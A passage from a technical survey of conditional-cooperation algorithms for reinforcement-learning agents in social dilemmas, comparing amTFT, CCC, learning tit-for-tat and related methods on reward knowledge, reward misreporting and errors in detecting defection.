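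The clearest failure came in the version of Pong with rare, large penalties. Two amTFT agents scored −3.6, compared with −0.7 for two pure cooperators and −5.8 for two defectors, so they kept less than half of the gain from cooperation. An agent with exact debits would have behaved as in ordinary Pong, but amTFT estimates debits from simulated games, and rare penalties make those estimates noisy, which probably caused more false alarms. Stastny and colleagues had the same problem when long simulations made their amTFT agents detect defections that had not happened. Two CCC agents scored −0.2 in this game, so CCC cooperated best with its copy, even though a defector could exploit it there.

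Peysakhovich and Lerer paired agents that had never trained together, so their results are evidence about separately trained agents as well as exact copies. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained many pairs for the 2017 tournament but do not say whether opponents came from different runs. In both papers, paired copies shared a training method, a definition of cooperation and a rule for switching, and each started by cooperating. Neither paper reports a test that forced one copy to defect for a while and measured how long the pair took to resume cooperating.

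An experiment with a different kind of agent suggests that such tests matter. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built agents for the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent estimates whether its partner defected on purpose or by mistake, and learns how the partner responds. Without errors, two such agents cooperated almost perfectly over 5,000 rounds. When the probability of a player's move being flipped was raised from 10% to 15%, mutual cooperation fell to about a quarter of rounds. The same agent showed no such collapse when paired with tit-for-tat, at any error rate tested. Mahadew and Shock attribute the difference to feedback between the two learners. Each agent's retaliation makes the other more confident that its partner is hostile, whereas tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule.

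## What the agent must know about its partner's rewards

amTFT and CCC both start from a cooperative policy that maximizes the sum of the two players' rewards, and training that policy takes the partner's reward function. Between copies this is no obstacle, because a designer who knows one agent's rewards knows the other's. A partner from another company may want different things, and its owner may prefer to hide what they are.

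amTFT relies on the partner's reward function most heavily. It needs the function in training and again during play, when it simulates how the game would continue and adds up the partner's rewards to find the debit and the length of the punishment. CCC needs both players' rewards in training but only its own in play.

Some agents keep learning while they play. *Towards cooperation in learning games*, by Clifton and Riché, proposes one called learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT). It trains its cooperative policy on the sum of the rewards it observes and its punishing policy on the negative of the partner's reward, so it has to see the partner's reward at every step. Agents that use foolproof cooperative learning, a 2020 method by Jacq and colleagues, also have to see it. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* describes that method as giving agents access to each other's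 actions and rewards.

Advantage Alignment, introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), needs the partner's rewards only in training. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the player could expect from that state. The method makes actions that benefit the partner more likely if the agent's own past advantages add up to a positive number, and less likely if the sum is negative. Training fits a second value function to the partner's rewards to estimate which actions benefit the partner, but the finished policy doesn't use that function. In a bargaining game where the two sides normally keep their valuations private, Duque and colleagues made the valuations public because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

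| Method | Partner's rewards in training | Partner's rewards in play |
|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Needed | Needed, as a known function |
| CCC | Needed | Not needed |
| L-TFT | Trains during play | Needed at every step |
| Foolproof cooperative learning | Trains during play | Needed at every step |
| Advantage Alignment | Needed, to estimate advantages | Not needed |

### Underestimating what the partner gains

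Suppose amTFT plays the standard dilemma with δ = 0.9 and α = 1.5, and estimates the partner's temptation payoff as 4 when it is 5. It calculates a debit of 1 instead of 2. The punishment must reduce the partner's payoff by more than 1.5, and one round of mutual defection reduces it by 2, so the agent defects for one round. But the partner gained 2 by defecting, and the punishment, which comes a round later, takes away only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

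A partner that defects in every round now earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, for a discounted total of about 31.1, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. The agent averages 0.5 per round, half its security level. With these settings, any estimate of the temptation between 3 and about 4.3 leads to the same one-round punishment. An estimate of 3 or less leads to no punishment, because the debit is zero or negative.

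The multiplier α gives some protection against underestimates. If the agent estimates a debit of $\hat d$ and the true gain is $d$, the punishment still deters as long as α is at least $d/(\delta \hat d)$. If the estimate is half the true gain, α must be at least 2.22 here, and if the estimate is zero, no multiplier is large enough.

The agent can also misjudge how much a punishment reduces its partner's reward. If mutual defection gives the partner 2 per round and the agent assumes 1, the usual two rounds of punishment reduce the partner's return by 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, which is again less than the 2 it gained by defecting. The figures in these examples follow from the published rule. CCC avoids both errors during play because it never estimates the partner's gains or losses. Its cooperative policy would also stay the same, because mutual cooperation gives the highest total under both the true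 and the mistaken payoffs.

### Misreporting rewards

A partner could deliberately cause the first of these errors by reporting a temptation payoff of 4. It would still have to defect to profit from the lie, and the agent would see the defection. A different lie lets the partner profit while always following the cooperative policy.

Suppose the partner reports all its payoffs doubled, as 10, 6, 2 and 0. The designer trains the cooperative policy on the sum of the agent's payoffs and the reported ones:

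| Joint choice | Agent's payoff | Partner's true payoff | Partner's reported payoff | Total used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total reward is highest when the agent cooperates and the partner defects, so the two "cooperative" policies prescribe this. Over 100 rounds, the partner earns 500 and the agent earns nothing, although the agent could have secured 100.

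amTFT has no defection to detect. The partner does exactly what its cooperative policy prescribes, so every debit is zero. The incentive theorem is not violated either. All its premises hold for the reported payoffs, and its conclusion is true even for the real ones: the partner does best by following its cooperative policy, which earns it 5 points in every round, the most the game allows. The theorem shows that a partner gains nothing by departing from the cooperative policy. Whether that policy is a good deal for the agent is a separate matter, and the lie has already settled it.

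CCC fails in the same way. The two averages that set its threshold are now both 0, so the threshold is 0. Under the published rule, the agent defects in the second round and cooperates in all the others. The single point it earns by defecting keeps its average above 0 in every later round.

The theorem about CCC assumes that both players earn less from mutual defection than from cooperation, and the designer can see from the agent's own payoffs that this is false here. The designer could therefore stop this lie by rejecting any cooperative policy that gives the agent less than mutual defection, but this check would not stop every lie. Suppose the players also had a joint option that gave the agent 1.1 and the partner 4.5. Its true total is 5.6, less than the 6 from mutual cooperation, but doubling the partner's reported payoffs would raise it to 10.1, the highest of any option. This option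 would pass the check, and the agent would get 1.1 points per round instead of the 3 it would have got from honest reports.

The agent could never detect the doubling by observing its partner, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the partner's preferences between policies, and so its behavior, unchanged. In the standard dilemma, any factor above 1.5 makes the total reward higher when the partner exploits the agent than when both cooperate. In Coins, the factor must be above 3, leaving distances aside. An honest partner could cause the same problem by measuring its rewards in smaller units, because a sum of two players' rewards means little unless they share a scale.

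### Making honesty pay

Clifton and Riché say that known reward functions are perhaps their most restrictive assumption, and that a complete framework would have to deal with the incentive to misrepresent rewards. They propose allowing for uncertainty about the other player's rewards, as in Bayesian games, where players know only the probability of each possible set of payoffs. They add that this may require better methods of inferring preferences. They also suggest mechanism design, the study of rules under which people do best by telling the truth.

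Inference can reveal what a partner prefers but not the scale of its rewards, for the reason just given. A Bayesian agent would have to make its own assumptions about scale, and its protection would be only as good as those assumptions.

Mechanism design works better in principle. Suppose the partner has to pay 3 points per round minus whatever the chosen cooperative policy earns the agent. If the partner reports its payoffs honestly, the players cooperate, and it pays nothing and keeps 3. If it reports double its true payoffs, it earns 5 but the agent earns nothing, so it pays 3 and keeps 2. This is a simple case of the payments the economist Theodore Groves described in 1973. They charge the partner for what its report makes the agent lose, so the partner does best when the players' true total is highest.

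Such payments need somebody to collect them. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026), about a planner who sets prices based on what people say they want, notes that collecting money after each report is often infeasible. Its method instead relies partly on people not knowing whether overstating or understating would help them. If they also want to avoid the worse outcome, they have no reason to misreport. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the partner knows which kind of misreport would help it.

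Researchers have studied the same problem in systems that serve many people. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a policy trained on people's judgments to maximize their average welfare. It calls a training method strategyproof if nobody can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report, and ε-strategyproof if nobody can gain more than ε this way. By this standard, training on the sum of reported rewards does badly even in the standard dilemma, where the lie is worth 2 points per round. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) adds payments. Its experiments vary how far one group distorts its reported preferences and measure the value the group gets from the resulting model, minus what it pays.

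A less demanding approach is to ask only for rankings. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) constructs a mechanism that gives people served by the same robot an incentive to reveal their true order of preference. Rankings would not help amTFT, because its cooperative policy depends on whether the partner's temptation payoff is 5 or 10, and the partner ranks the four outcomes in the same order in both cases.

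Designers could also replace the sum with a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of each player's rewards, such as the product of the players' gains over mutual defection. In the standard dilemma, this product favors mutual cooperation whatever factor the partner multiplies its rewards by, though more elaborate lies could still distort it. It is harder to train with because, as Clifton and Riché point out, this kind of welfare function has no Bellman equation, the step-by-step recursion on which standard reinforcement learning depends.

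Honesty matters just as much when agents exchange rewards while they learn. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor replies with the difference between that reward and its own average reward, and both sides then adjust the rewards they learn from. If a defector with 5 points meets a victim that has been averaging 0, the adjustment leaves the defector with 0 and the victim with 5, so learning favors cooperation. This remains true if all rewards are scaled by the same factor or shifted by the same amount.

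The proof assumes that every agent follows the protocol truthfully, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalize agents unfairly and undermine cooperation. A selfish partner can also cheat more simply by training on its original reward, because the adjustment changes the reward an agent learns from but not the reward it earns.

### Using one's own rewards as a stand-in

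An agent can avoid being deceived by false reports of its partner's rewards by estimating what it would have earned in the partner's place, without asking the partner. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what the others do and experience. If all agents have the same reward function, this estimates the others' actual rewards.

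One test game is Clean Up, in which agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Five agents that saw each other's true rewards and cared about the average produced the most apples, 1,530, but the poorest of them earned nothing. Agents that disliked inequality and used their own reward models produced about 12% less, but shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

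Mohamed and colleagues then made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, which violated the assumption that all agents share a reward function. The agents' estimates of each other's rewards were now wrong, but they still divided the returns more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards, and their total return was similar. Every agent in a group used the same method, so these experiments are evidence of cooperation but not of resistance to exploitation.

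#### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), which Francesco Morri and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same idea to a conditional cooperator. The agent learns a Q function for its own reward, $Q(s, a, b)$, where *a* is its own action and *b* is the partner's. It also learns to predict the partner's response, $\hat b$, to each action it might take. The prediction draws on a running summary of the partner's past behavior. To judge an action, the agent adds its own expected reward to what it would expect if the two players had traded actions:

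$$Q^C = Q(s, a, b) + w\,Q(s, \hat b, a).$$

The weight *w* is the designer's choice. Training on $Q^C$ produces the cooperative policy. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives $Q^D$ and an adversarial policy, which tries to lower the partner's reward as well as raise the agent's own. For one round of the standard dilemma with *w* = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Agent's action | Predicted response | Own payoff | Payoff with actions traded | $Q^C$ | $Q^D$ |
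|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Because the game is symmetric, $Q^C$ is the players' total and $Q^D$ is the agent's lead. If the partner's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, cooperating has a higher $Q^C$ and a lower $Q^D$ than defecting.

To switch between the two policies, the agent uses a cumulative sum, a statistical tool for detecting change. At each step it calculates a shortfall $x_t$: the value it would expect if the partner acted as its own cooperative policy would, minus the value of what the partner actually did. It then updates the tally

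$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + x_t).$$

When the tally exceeds a threshold, the agent follows the adversarial policy for *K* steps, resets the tally to zero and returns to cooperation. In a single round of the standard dilemma, a defection against a cooperating agent produces a shortfall of 3, the agent's loss, while amTFT would record the partner's gain of 2. Because RQA counts the agent's loss, it would react to the "harm" action that amTFT ignores. The tally cannot fall below zero, so a partner cannot build up credit for later defections, which it can do with CCC.

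#### What replaces known rewards

Morri and colleagues require both players to have the same actions and the same "game logic", instead of requiring the agent to know its partner's rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players rank the four outcomes in the same order, even if the numbers differ. The partner that doubled its payoffs would gain nothing, because RQA never uses them. For the same reason, RQA may miss the highest total payoff when a partner's stakes really are twice as high.

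The formula also swaps the players' actions but not their positions. This makes no difference in a matrix game, but on a board the formula gives the value of making the partner's move from the agent's own square, which may be only weakly related to the partner's reward. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this problem by centering each observation on the agent that receives it.

Choosing the settings still requires some knowledge of the partner's payoffs. The designer fixes *K* in advance instead of deriving it from the partner's potential losses. If the *m*th defection in the standard dilemma triggers *K* rounds of punishment, a constant defector averages (5*m* + *K*)/(*m* + *K*), which is below 3 only if *K* is greater than *m*. Other payoffs would change this requirement. In the experiments, the settings were chosen by searching for the highest cumulative reward, a term the paper elsewhere uses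 for both players' total. The printed formula for updating the policies also averages over the partner's actual policy, which the agent supposedly cannot see, though the agent could use its own prediction instead.

#### The experiments

Morri and colleagues tested RQA in three matrix games. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting together, but one who hunts alone loses a point. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other.

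Pairs of cooperative RQA agents reached the highest possible total in all three games. QMIX, which trains on both players' combined reward, did not reach it in any of them. The RQA agents did equally well when the payoffs were unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player's payoffs stayed the same while the other's became 9, 7, −2 and −4. Mutual cooperation still gave the highest total in that version, so the game did not test the case where a shared ranking points to the wrong outcome.

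Without the switch, the cooperative policy was easy to exploit. Against a selfish learner trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, it averaged 0.7 per round in the prisoner's dilemma while the learner took 3.7. With the switch, the PPO learner came to cooperate. The table gives the two players' combined reward per round at the end of training:

| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO learners | PPO and pre-trained RQA | PPO and RQA that is still learning |
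|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The last column is the most impressive, because that agent had neither prior training nor access to its partner's rewards.

Results were less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Clean Up in which players can also temporarily disable each other with a "zap". Two PPO learners had a combined score of 14, a PPO learner and a switching RQA agent scored 16, and a PPO learner and an RQA agent that always cooperated scored 18. These differences are uncertain because there were five runs and error margins of up to 5 points. The switching agent got its partner to clean somewhat more, but it also attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 in games between two cooperative RQA agents.

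The paper does not support these results with a theorem. It does not bound how much RQA can lose or show that cooperation is a partner's best response. RQA was tested only with PPO learners and copies of itself.

### Playing without seeing any payoffs

An agent can protect itself to some extent without seeing its own rewards. Feldman, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2010) showed that a "copycat" strategy can do about as well as its opponent in a repeated symmetric zero-sum game when the player sees only the opponent's actions. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) extends the result to Markov games. The learner knows neither the payoffs nor how the state changes, while its opponent may know everything.

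The learner keeps a made-up payoff table for each state. Whenever the players choose different actions, it lowers the table's payoff for that pair and raises the payoff for the reversed pair. It then plays the safest strategy for the updated table. Over time, this makes each pair of actions occur about equally often in either order, so the real payoffs cancel out. With *n* actions, |*S*| states and *T* episodes of *H* steps each, the learner's expected total payoff stays within a constant times $n\sqrt{T|S|H}$ of zero, so its average per episode shrinks toward zero as *T* grows.

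Ablin and Cohen also extend the result to symmetric games that are not zero-sum, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In these games, it limits the expected gap between the two players' totals. Their conclusion that the learner is never exploited holds only in the "nearly unbeatable" sense. The guarantee is also weaker than tit-for-tat's, because the permitted gap grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while tit-for-tat's partner can never get more than 5 points ahead.

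The guarantee also gives no reason to cooperate. Two agents that always defect satisfy it with a gap of zero, while earning 1 point each per round. An agent that sees no payoffs could hardly be designed to do better, since it cannot tell mutual cooperation from mutual defection.

The theorem also does not cover the larger social dilemmas, because it requires that swapping the players' actions in any state also swaps their payoffs. Coins does not meet this requirement. A player next to a coin can pick it up by moving left, but its partner across the board gets nothing for the same move.

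## When detection of defection is inaccurate

Every conditional cooperator tests whether its partner has defected. A false positive leads it to punish a partner that cooperated, and a false negative leads it to overlook a defection. A stricter test catches more defections but also causes the agent to punish more cooperators.

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 misreads each of its partner's moves with probability 10%. It counts apparent defections over 20 rounds and punishes if the count reaches a limit. A partner that always cooperates will seem to defect twice on average. A cheat that defects at random in a quarter of the rounds will seem to defect six times. The binomial distribution gives the error rates:

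| Apparent defections that trigger punishment | Cooperators punished | Cheats missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 4% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 11% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 24% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 42% |

No limit keeps both errors below 10%. Extending the test to 100 rounds, with a limit of 20, brings both errors below 1%, but by then the cheat has defected about 25 times instead of 5. A more accurate test therefore gives the partner more time to profit from defecting.

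Observation errors also undo the guarantees of tit-for-tat. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that tit-for-tat equalizes the two players' long-run payoffs if it sees every move correctly, but generally not if it misreads some. With 10% of moves misread, it cooperates with a constant defector in a tenth of all rounds, so it averages 0.9 points per round and its partner 1.4. Its shortfall and its partner's lead now grow for as long as the game lasts. When it saw every move correctly, the shortfall never exceeded 1 point and the lead never exceeded 5.

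### How amTFT and CCC trade one error for the other

amTFT has two settings that matter here. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that a higher threshold τ tolerates larger errors in the debits but weakens the partner's incentive to cooperate. A higher α makes defection more costly, but it also makes each false positive more costly.

The effect of α can be worked out for the version without a threshold. Suppose the agent recognizes every real defection but mistakes a cooperative move for a defection with probability *f*. A partner that always cooperates then gets 3 points per round for 1/*f* rounds on average, followed by nothing during *k* rounds of punishment. Its average is 3/(1 + *fk*). With δ = 0.9, the averages per round are:

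| α | *k* | Constant cooperator, *f* = 2% | Constant cooperator, *f* = 10% | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.88 | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.63 | 1.76 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 22 | 2.08 | 0.94 | 1.17 |

When false alarms are frequent and punishments are very long, a partner that always cooperates earns less than one that always defects. A partner that knew when the agent was punishing could defect in those rounds and average about 1.6, so it would still benefit from cooperating the rest of the time.

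A threshold helps only a little. With τ = 5, it takes three apparent defections to trigger a punishment, so at *f* = 10% the agent punishes a cooperator after 30 rounds on average instead of 10. But under the published pseudocode each punishment now lasts five rounds instead of two, so the cooperator's average rises only from 2.50 to 2.57. The constant defector's average rises more, from 2.33 to 2.50, because it gets more free defections. The advantage of cooperating therefore shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07 points per round. Because amTFT's tally never fades, even rare mistakes add up to a punishment in a long enough game.

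CCC also has two settings, *q* and α. At each step, the agent compares its total reward so far with

$$(1-\alpha)\,R_{CC}^{q} + \alpha\,\bar R_{CD}.$$

Here $R_{CC}^{q}$ is the *q*-th percentile of the agent's total in simulated games between two cooperators, and $\bar R_{CD}$ is its average total when it cooperates and the partner defects. Suppose that at some step the simulated cooperators have 200 points on average, the 10th percentile is 180, and the average against a defector is 100. With α = 0.05 the threshold is 176, so the agent can lose 24 points to a partner before reacting. With α = 0.2 the threshold is 164, and it can lose 36.

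With *q* = 10, at most about a tenth of cooperative games should fall below the threshold at any given step. The share that falls below it at some point is larger, because the agent checks at every step. The percentile is also uncertain, because Peysakhovich and Lerer estimated it in the tournaments from 32 simulated games. The 10th percentile of 32 games is roughly the third- or fourth-lowest result, and the true share of cooperative games below that result could easily be 5% or 15%.

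### Estimating a debit

In the prisoner's dilemma, amTFT can read a debit off the payoffs. In Coins or Pong, it has to simulate how the game might continue:

1. If the partner took the action that its cooperative policy prescribes, the debit is zero.
2. Otherwise, the agent simulates 2*B* copies of the game for *M* steps. In half of them the partner starts with the action it really took, and in the other half with the prescribed action. Both players then follow their cooperative policies.
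3. The debit is the difference between the partner's average total in the two halves.

This estimate is correct on average if there are enough simulations and they are long enough. If the number of simulations, *B*, is too small, the estimate is noisy, and if their length, *M*, is too small, it omits later consequences. Longer simulations also include more random events unrelated to the partner's action, so a larger *M* requires a larger *B*.

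Because the simulated partner cooperates after its first action, a step toward the agent's coin usually has a debit near zero. amTFT therefore counts only the step onto the coin as defection and cannot punish the partner for approaching it.

The alternative to these computationally intensive simulations is to train a network to predict the Q function. Lerer and Peysakhovich give two reasons why such a network is hard to train well enough.

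amTFT adds up the debits, so errors in the same direction accumulate. Suppose a cooperative partner takes a different but equally good route at 100 steps of a 500-step game of Coins, and the network overestimates each debit by 0.1. The tally then reaches 10, as if the partner had stolen ten coins. If the network instead underestimates each debit by 0.1, the partner builds up a credit of 10. It could then steal ten coins, losing the agent 20 points, before its tally rose above zero. Random errors do less damage because they partly cancel. A hundred independent errors with a typical size of 0.1 add up to only about 1.

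The network also needs accurate values for actions that cooperative play never samples. Two cooperators in Coins never take each other's coins, so a network trained on their games has no examples of theft. Its value estimates are therefore least reliable for the actions that amTFT needs to detect.

Lerer and Peysakhovich got around this in Coins with a second round of training. They kept the cooperative policy fixed and had one player mix cooperative, defecting and random behavior while its partner cooperated. From these games, the network learned what each action would be worth if both players cooperated afterward. The resulting debits were good enough to maintain cooperation, though the agent still performed worse than it did with simulations.

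### The cost of judging actions instead of their value

An agent could avoid estimating debits by checking only whether its partner's action matches the prescribed one. Grim, the version of grim trigger in the 2017 tournament, did this. Its SelfMatch score in Coins was 2, compared with 63 for amTFT. Its IncentC was −59, so a partner did far better by defecting than by cooperating.

Both numbers reflect how often two cooperators disagree about harmless details. Suppose each player's action differs from what the other expects at 5% of steps. The chance that two Grim agents are still cooperating after 50 steps is then $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. For a 90% chance of cooperating for 500 steps, each player's action could differ from what the other expects at no more than about one step in 10,000.

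amTFT ignores such details because it judges value. But Grim also never forgives, so a single error costs it the rest of the game, while amTFT can recover from one. The tournament did not include a version of Grim with short punishments, which would have separated the two effects.

### Pong with rare penalties

Accurate debits protect amTFT in a game where CCC fails: Risky Pong, the version in which a conceded point costs 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Peysakhovich and Lerer reused the policies from ordinary Pong, since expected rewards are the same. In games of 1,000 steps, the scores were:

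| Risky Pong | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Defecting policy | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −3.1 | 2.5 |

CCC lost about half as much to a defector as the pure cooperator did. amTFT was about as safe as in ordinary Pong and, unlike CCC, still made cooperation the better choice.

CCC fails in Risky Pong because a defector scores too few times in a game to be detected reliably. The results in ordinary Pong imply that a defector scores about 12 times against a pure cooperator in 1,000 steps. In ordinary Pong, each of those points reduces the cooperator's reward at once. In Risky Pong, each has only a 10% chance of bringing a penalty, so the chance that none of the 12 does is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. In such a game, a CCC agent would have no sign that its partner was defecting. In the other games, the first penalty is 20 points, so much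 of the damage is done by the time it arrives.

amTFT can react to the first point, since its simulations show that the partner's action was worth more than cooperating. It pays for this with computation. A single risky penalty has a standard deviation of 6 points. If every simulated game contained one, the agent would need nearly 300 simulations in each half to bring the typical error of a debit down to 0.5.

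The theorem about CCC still holds in Risky Pong. A player who concedes loses 2 points on average in both versions, so the long-run averages and the threshold are the same. After 24 conceded points the chance of having seen no penalty is 8%, and after 50 it is 0.5%. If the game went on, a constant defector would eventually push the agent's average below the threshold and end up with the mutual-defection payoff. But the theorem guarantees nothing about the first 1,000 steps. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that CCC may need long games when rewards are very random, or when the starting position affects them for a long time.

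Peysakhovich and Lerer compare CCC with people in a 2009 experiment by Cushman and colleagues. One player divided money by rolling either a die that usually gave an even split or one that usually did not. An agent like CCC would respond to an unlucky roll of the fair die as if the player had defected. People also reacted strongly to the roll, more than would be optimal. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent should combine evidence about intentions and outcomes, but they did not build one.

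### Learning tit-for-tat

amTFT and CCC both compare the partner with policies that were fixed before the game. Learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which Clifton and Riché proposed in 2020, has a harder task, because both players are still learning. A partner that is learning to cooperate makes mistakes and tries things at random. L-TFT has to tell this apart from deliberate defection.

In an earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, by Clifton and Riché, proved a theorem for agents that can each verify whether their partner is following the agreed learning algorithm. Play proceeds in blocks, and a defection in one block leads to punishment in the next. Under several further conditions, two such agents form a learning equilibrium, so neither owner gains in the long run by switching to another algorithm. The theorem does not cover agents that must infer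 the algorithm from their partner's actions. For that case, Clifton and Riché built a statistical test and studied it in experiments.

#### The test

L-TFT fits two models to its partner's recent actions. The restricted model assumes that the partner is learning to maximize the players' total reward and that it explores, choosing better actions more often but sometimes trying others. A "temperature" controls how random these choices are, and L-TFT picks the starting temperature that fits best. The flexible model learns to predict the partner's actions without assuming anything about the partner's goal.

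At the end of each episode of 20 steps, the agent tests whether the restricted model fits much worse:

1. It computes how probable each recent action was under either model.
2. It draws many random samples from these results and, for each sample, subtracts the flexible model's average log probability from the restricted model's.
3. It takes the *q*-th quantile of these differences and averages it with the values from recent episodes.
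4. If the average is below zero, the agent concludes that its partner is not cooperating and punishes it for one episode.

A higher *q* makes the test more lenient. When *q* = 0.95, about 95% of the differences have to favor the flexible model before the agent punishes, compared with about 55% when *q* = 0.55.

The test relies on actions, so it can make the same mistake as Grim. At a low temperature, small differences in estimated value become large differences in probability. If one route to a coin has an estimated value of 10.0 and another 9.9, a temperature of 0.02 makes the first about 150 times as likely. A cooperator that takes the second route then looks like a defector. To fix this, Clifton and Riché treated values within 0.25 of one another as equal. In the earlier draft, they instead kept the policies from becoming too predictable, and reported needing a fair amount of tuning.

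L-TFT also announces when it is punishing. Its partner then suspends the test and does not retaliate, which prevents the cycles of punishment that two copies of amTFT can get stuck in. But the published algorithm does not check whether an announced punishment is justified, so L-TFT would keep cooperating with a partner that defected in every episode and announced each defection as punishment. Clifton and Riché did not test this kind of cheating.

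#### An exploiter that knows the test

They did test an exploiter that simulates L-TFT's test on its own behavior. It keeps a cooperative policy, a selfish policy, and estimates of how its actions would look under both of L-TFT's models. It acts selfishly when it expects to pass the test and cooperates when it expects to fail. It does not plan further ahead.

The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with slightly noisy rewards. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1, and mutual defection gave each −2. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the other got −3. An exploiter that knew the correct *q* ended up cooperating with L-TFT in this game and in Coins.

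In practice, the owners of two agents would not know each other's settings. Clifton and Riché therefore set up a game between the owners. One chooses the *q* of an L-TFT agent. The other chooses either L-TFT or an exploiter, with a *q* that is its own setting in one case and its guess about the agent in the other. These are the average rewards per step over 4,000 steps, with the agent's first:

| Partner | Agent with *q* = 0.55 | Agent with *q* = 0.75 | Agent with *q* = 0.95 |
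|---|---|---|---|
| L-TFT, 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.06 |
| L-TFT, 0.75 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.12, −1.10 |
| L-TFT, 0.95 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Exploiter, 0.55 | −1.03, −1.41 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 |
| Exploiter, 0.75 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 |
| Exploiter, 0.95 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The exploiter does best when it correctly expects a lenient test, getting −0.98 while the agent gets −1.41. If it expects a lenient test but faces a strict one, it gets −1.81, close to the payoff from constant mutual defection.

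No pair of fixed choices is stable. Against the exploiter that expects a lenient test, the agent's owner prefers the strict setting of 0.55. The partner's owner then does best with a strict L-TFT agent. Against strict L-TFT, the agent's owner does slightly better with the lenient setting of 0.95, which makes the exploiter attractive again. In the only equilibrium, both owners choose at random. The agent's owner picks 0.95 with probability 0.88 and 0.55 otherwise, while the partner's owner picks L-TFT at 0.55 with probability 0.88 and the exploiter that expects 0.95 otherwise. The expected payoffs are −1.23 for the agent and −1.08 for its partner.

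Clifton and Riché read this as some vulnerability to exploitation over short games, though the agent still does much better than the −2 from mutual defection. The table suggests that exploitation explains only part of the result. Two lenient L-TFT agents get −1.11 each without any cheating, probably because they are still learning. In equilibrium, the partner is usually a strict L-TFT agent, not an exploiter. A strict agent that wrongly punishes a cooperator earns more during the punishment, so false positives can shift payoffs in the same direction as cheating.

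The exact equilibrium is also uncertain. Against a strict L-TFT partner, the lenient setting earns only 0.07 more than the strict one, and the standard errors in the table are as large as 0.1. If that difference were due to chance, it would be stable for both owners to choose the strict setting, with payoffs of −1.28 and −1.20.

Given more time, every pairing in the table settled into mutual cooperation, with average payoffs within 0.03 of −1. This is likely in part because a learning partner explores less over time, which makes deliberate defection easier to detect. The result is encouraging, but it is experimental and covers only one kind of exploiter. No theorem limits what a partner can gain against L-TFT before cooperation sets in.

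### Newer ways to detect defection

Recent methods learn to recognize defection or control false positives mathematically. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict which of another player's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. With four possible actions, an action counts as a defection if the network gives it a probability above one quarter, and a higher probability brings a larger penalty. Imposing the penalty also reduces the agent's own reward.

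In Coins, a group's total reward was 24.6 with this network and 0.01 without it, so nearly all of the reward depended on detection. The network would also recognize the "harm" action that amTFT ignores. But it is trained on immediate rewards, so it can miss an action that causes harm later.

These scores come from agents that all used the method, and one part of the method looks easy to exploit. The agent punishes less often if earlier punishments did not reduce defection. Under the published formula, a partner that defects at a constant rate lowers the probability of punishment to 10% by the eleventh observation period, and further after that. This spares the agent the losses from useless fines, but rewards a partner for continuing to defect. In Coins, removing this feature changed the total reward by only 0.01.

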